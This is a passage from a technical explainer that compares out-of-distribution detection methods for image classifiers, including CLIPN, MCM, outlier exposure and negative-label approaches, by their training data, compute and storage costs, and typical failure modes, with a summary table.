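These savings matter only to someone who would otherwise train CLIP. Most builders download CLIP already trained, and their alternative to CLIPN is MCM or a list of negative labels, which need no training. Compared with those, all of CLIPN's training is extra work. A step with 16 images took 0.14 seconds for ViT-B-32 on a machine with four RTX 3090 cards. At that speed, ten epochs over three million image-text pairs would take about 73 hours. The real run used batches of 2,048 and was probably faster per image. The compute figures are for ViT-B-32, but the most accurate model was ViT-B-16, which produced the 31.1% in the alarm example and for which the paper gives no such figures. With ViT-B-32, FPR95 was 40.1%, so the detector would catch 60 of the 100 OOD images.

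Repeating the training also requires the external data. CC-3M is a list of captions and web addresses from which each user downloads the pictures, so the collection shrinks as websites disappear. Testing 1,000 random addresses takes a few minutes and estimates the share that still work to within about three percentage points. The losses are unlikely to be random, because when a site closes, all its pictures disappear together, so it is worth checking that the remaining captions still cover subjects close to the known classes. A builder who is content with one of the CLIP models that Wang and colleagues used can download their trained version and skip CC-3M.

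### What the detector costs in use

After training, OE adds no computation to running a classifier, because MSP needs only the outputs that the classifier already computes. Some detectors that don't use outliers are slower. Zhang and colleagues timed detectors on batches of 200 ImageNet images and found that several, including nearest-neighbour search, RotPred and ASH, took far longer than MSP, in some cases by orders of magnitude. Nearest-neighbour search also has to store the features of the ID training images, which take up about 10 GB for ImageNet's 1.28 million images and a ResNet-50 that produces 2,048 features per image. Stored features can also leak information about the training images, which matters if those are medical scans.

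CLIPN's second text encoder, the "no" encoder, needs to run only once for each class name, because the builder can store the resulting vectors and reuse them until the class list changes. For 1,000 classes and vectors of length 512, that is 512,000 numbers, or about 2 MB. These are the 0.51 million additional parameters that the paper gives for inference. Comparing an image with the stored vectors adds about 0.01% to the image encoder's computation. By the same calculation, NegLabel's 10,000 words take about 20 MB.

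If the builder's classifier is a different network, running CLIP is the larger overhead. The image encoder of ViT-B-32 has 87.9 million parameters, about eight times as many as a whole ResNet-18, and it must process every input. The table lists only what each kind of detector adds, leaving out CLIP and the classifier themselves.

| Method family | Data besides ID training images | Parameters trained | Added cost in use | Main failure |
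|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on a finished classifier (MSP, energy, nearest neighbours) | None | None | Almost none for MSP and energy; a search through stored features for nearest neighbours | The best score changes from one dataset to another, and near-OOD inputs often pass |
| Collected outliers (OE, energy margins, reject class) | An outlier set | The whole classifier | Almost none | Gains may vanish on inputs unlike the outliers |
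| Outliers made from ID data (VOS, BootOOD, ASCOOD) | None for the outliers, though some classifiers start from ImageNet pre-training | The whole classifier, plus parts that some methods discard after training | Little or none | The classifier learns to recognise how the outliers were made |
| Outliers from an image generator (Dream-OOD, OAL) | The generator's pre-training data | The whole classifier, and an image encoder for Dream-OOD | Little or none | The generator makes poor images of subjects it seldom met in training |
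| Class names with CLIP (MCM) | CLIP's pre-training data; no ID images needed | None | Almost none | ID images that match several names about equally well get low scores |
| "No" text encoder (CLIPN) | About three million captioned images and CLIP's pre-training data; no ID images needed | 37.8 or 85.1 million | One more stored vector per class | Probably weak where web captions seldom describe the subject, as in medicine |
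| Negative labels (NegLabel, EOE, NegRefine) | A dictionary or a language model, and CLIP's pre-training data; no ID images needed | None | One stored vector per word; NegRefine also encodes 25 phrases per image | Near-OOD inputs match a known class better than any added word |
| Learned prompts (LoCoOp, ID-like, LSN, NegPrompt) | CLIP's pre-training data | A few prompt vectors | Little or none | The negative examples come only from ID images, and new classes need new training |
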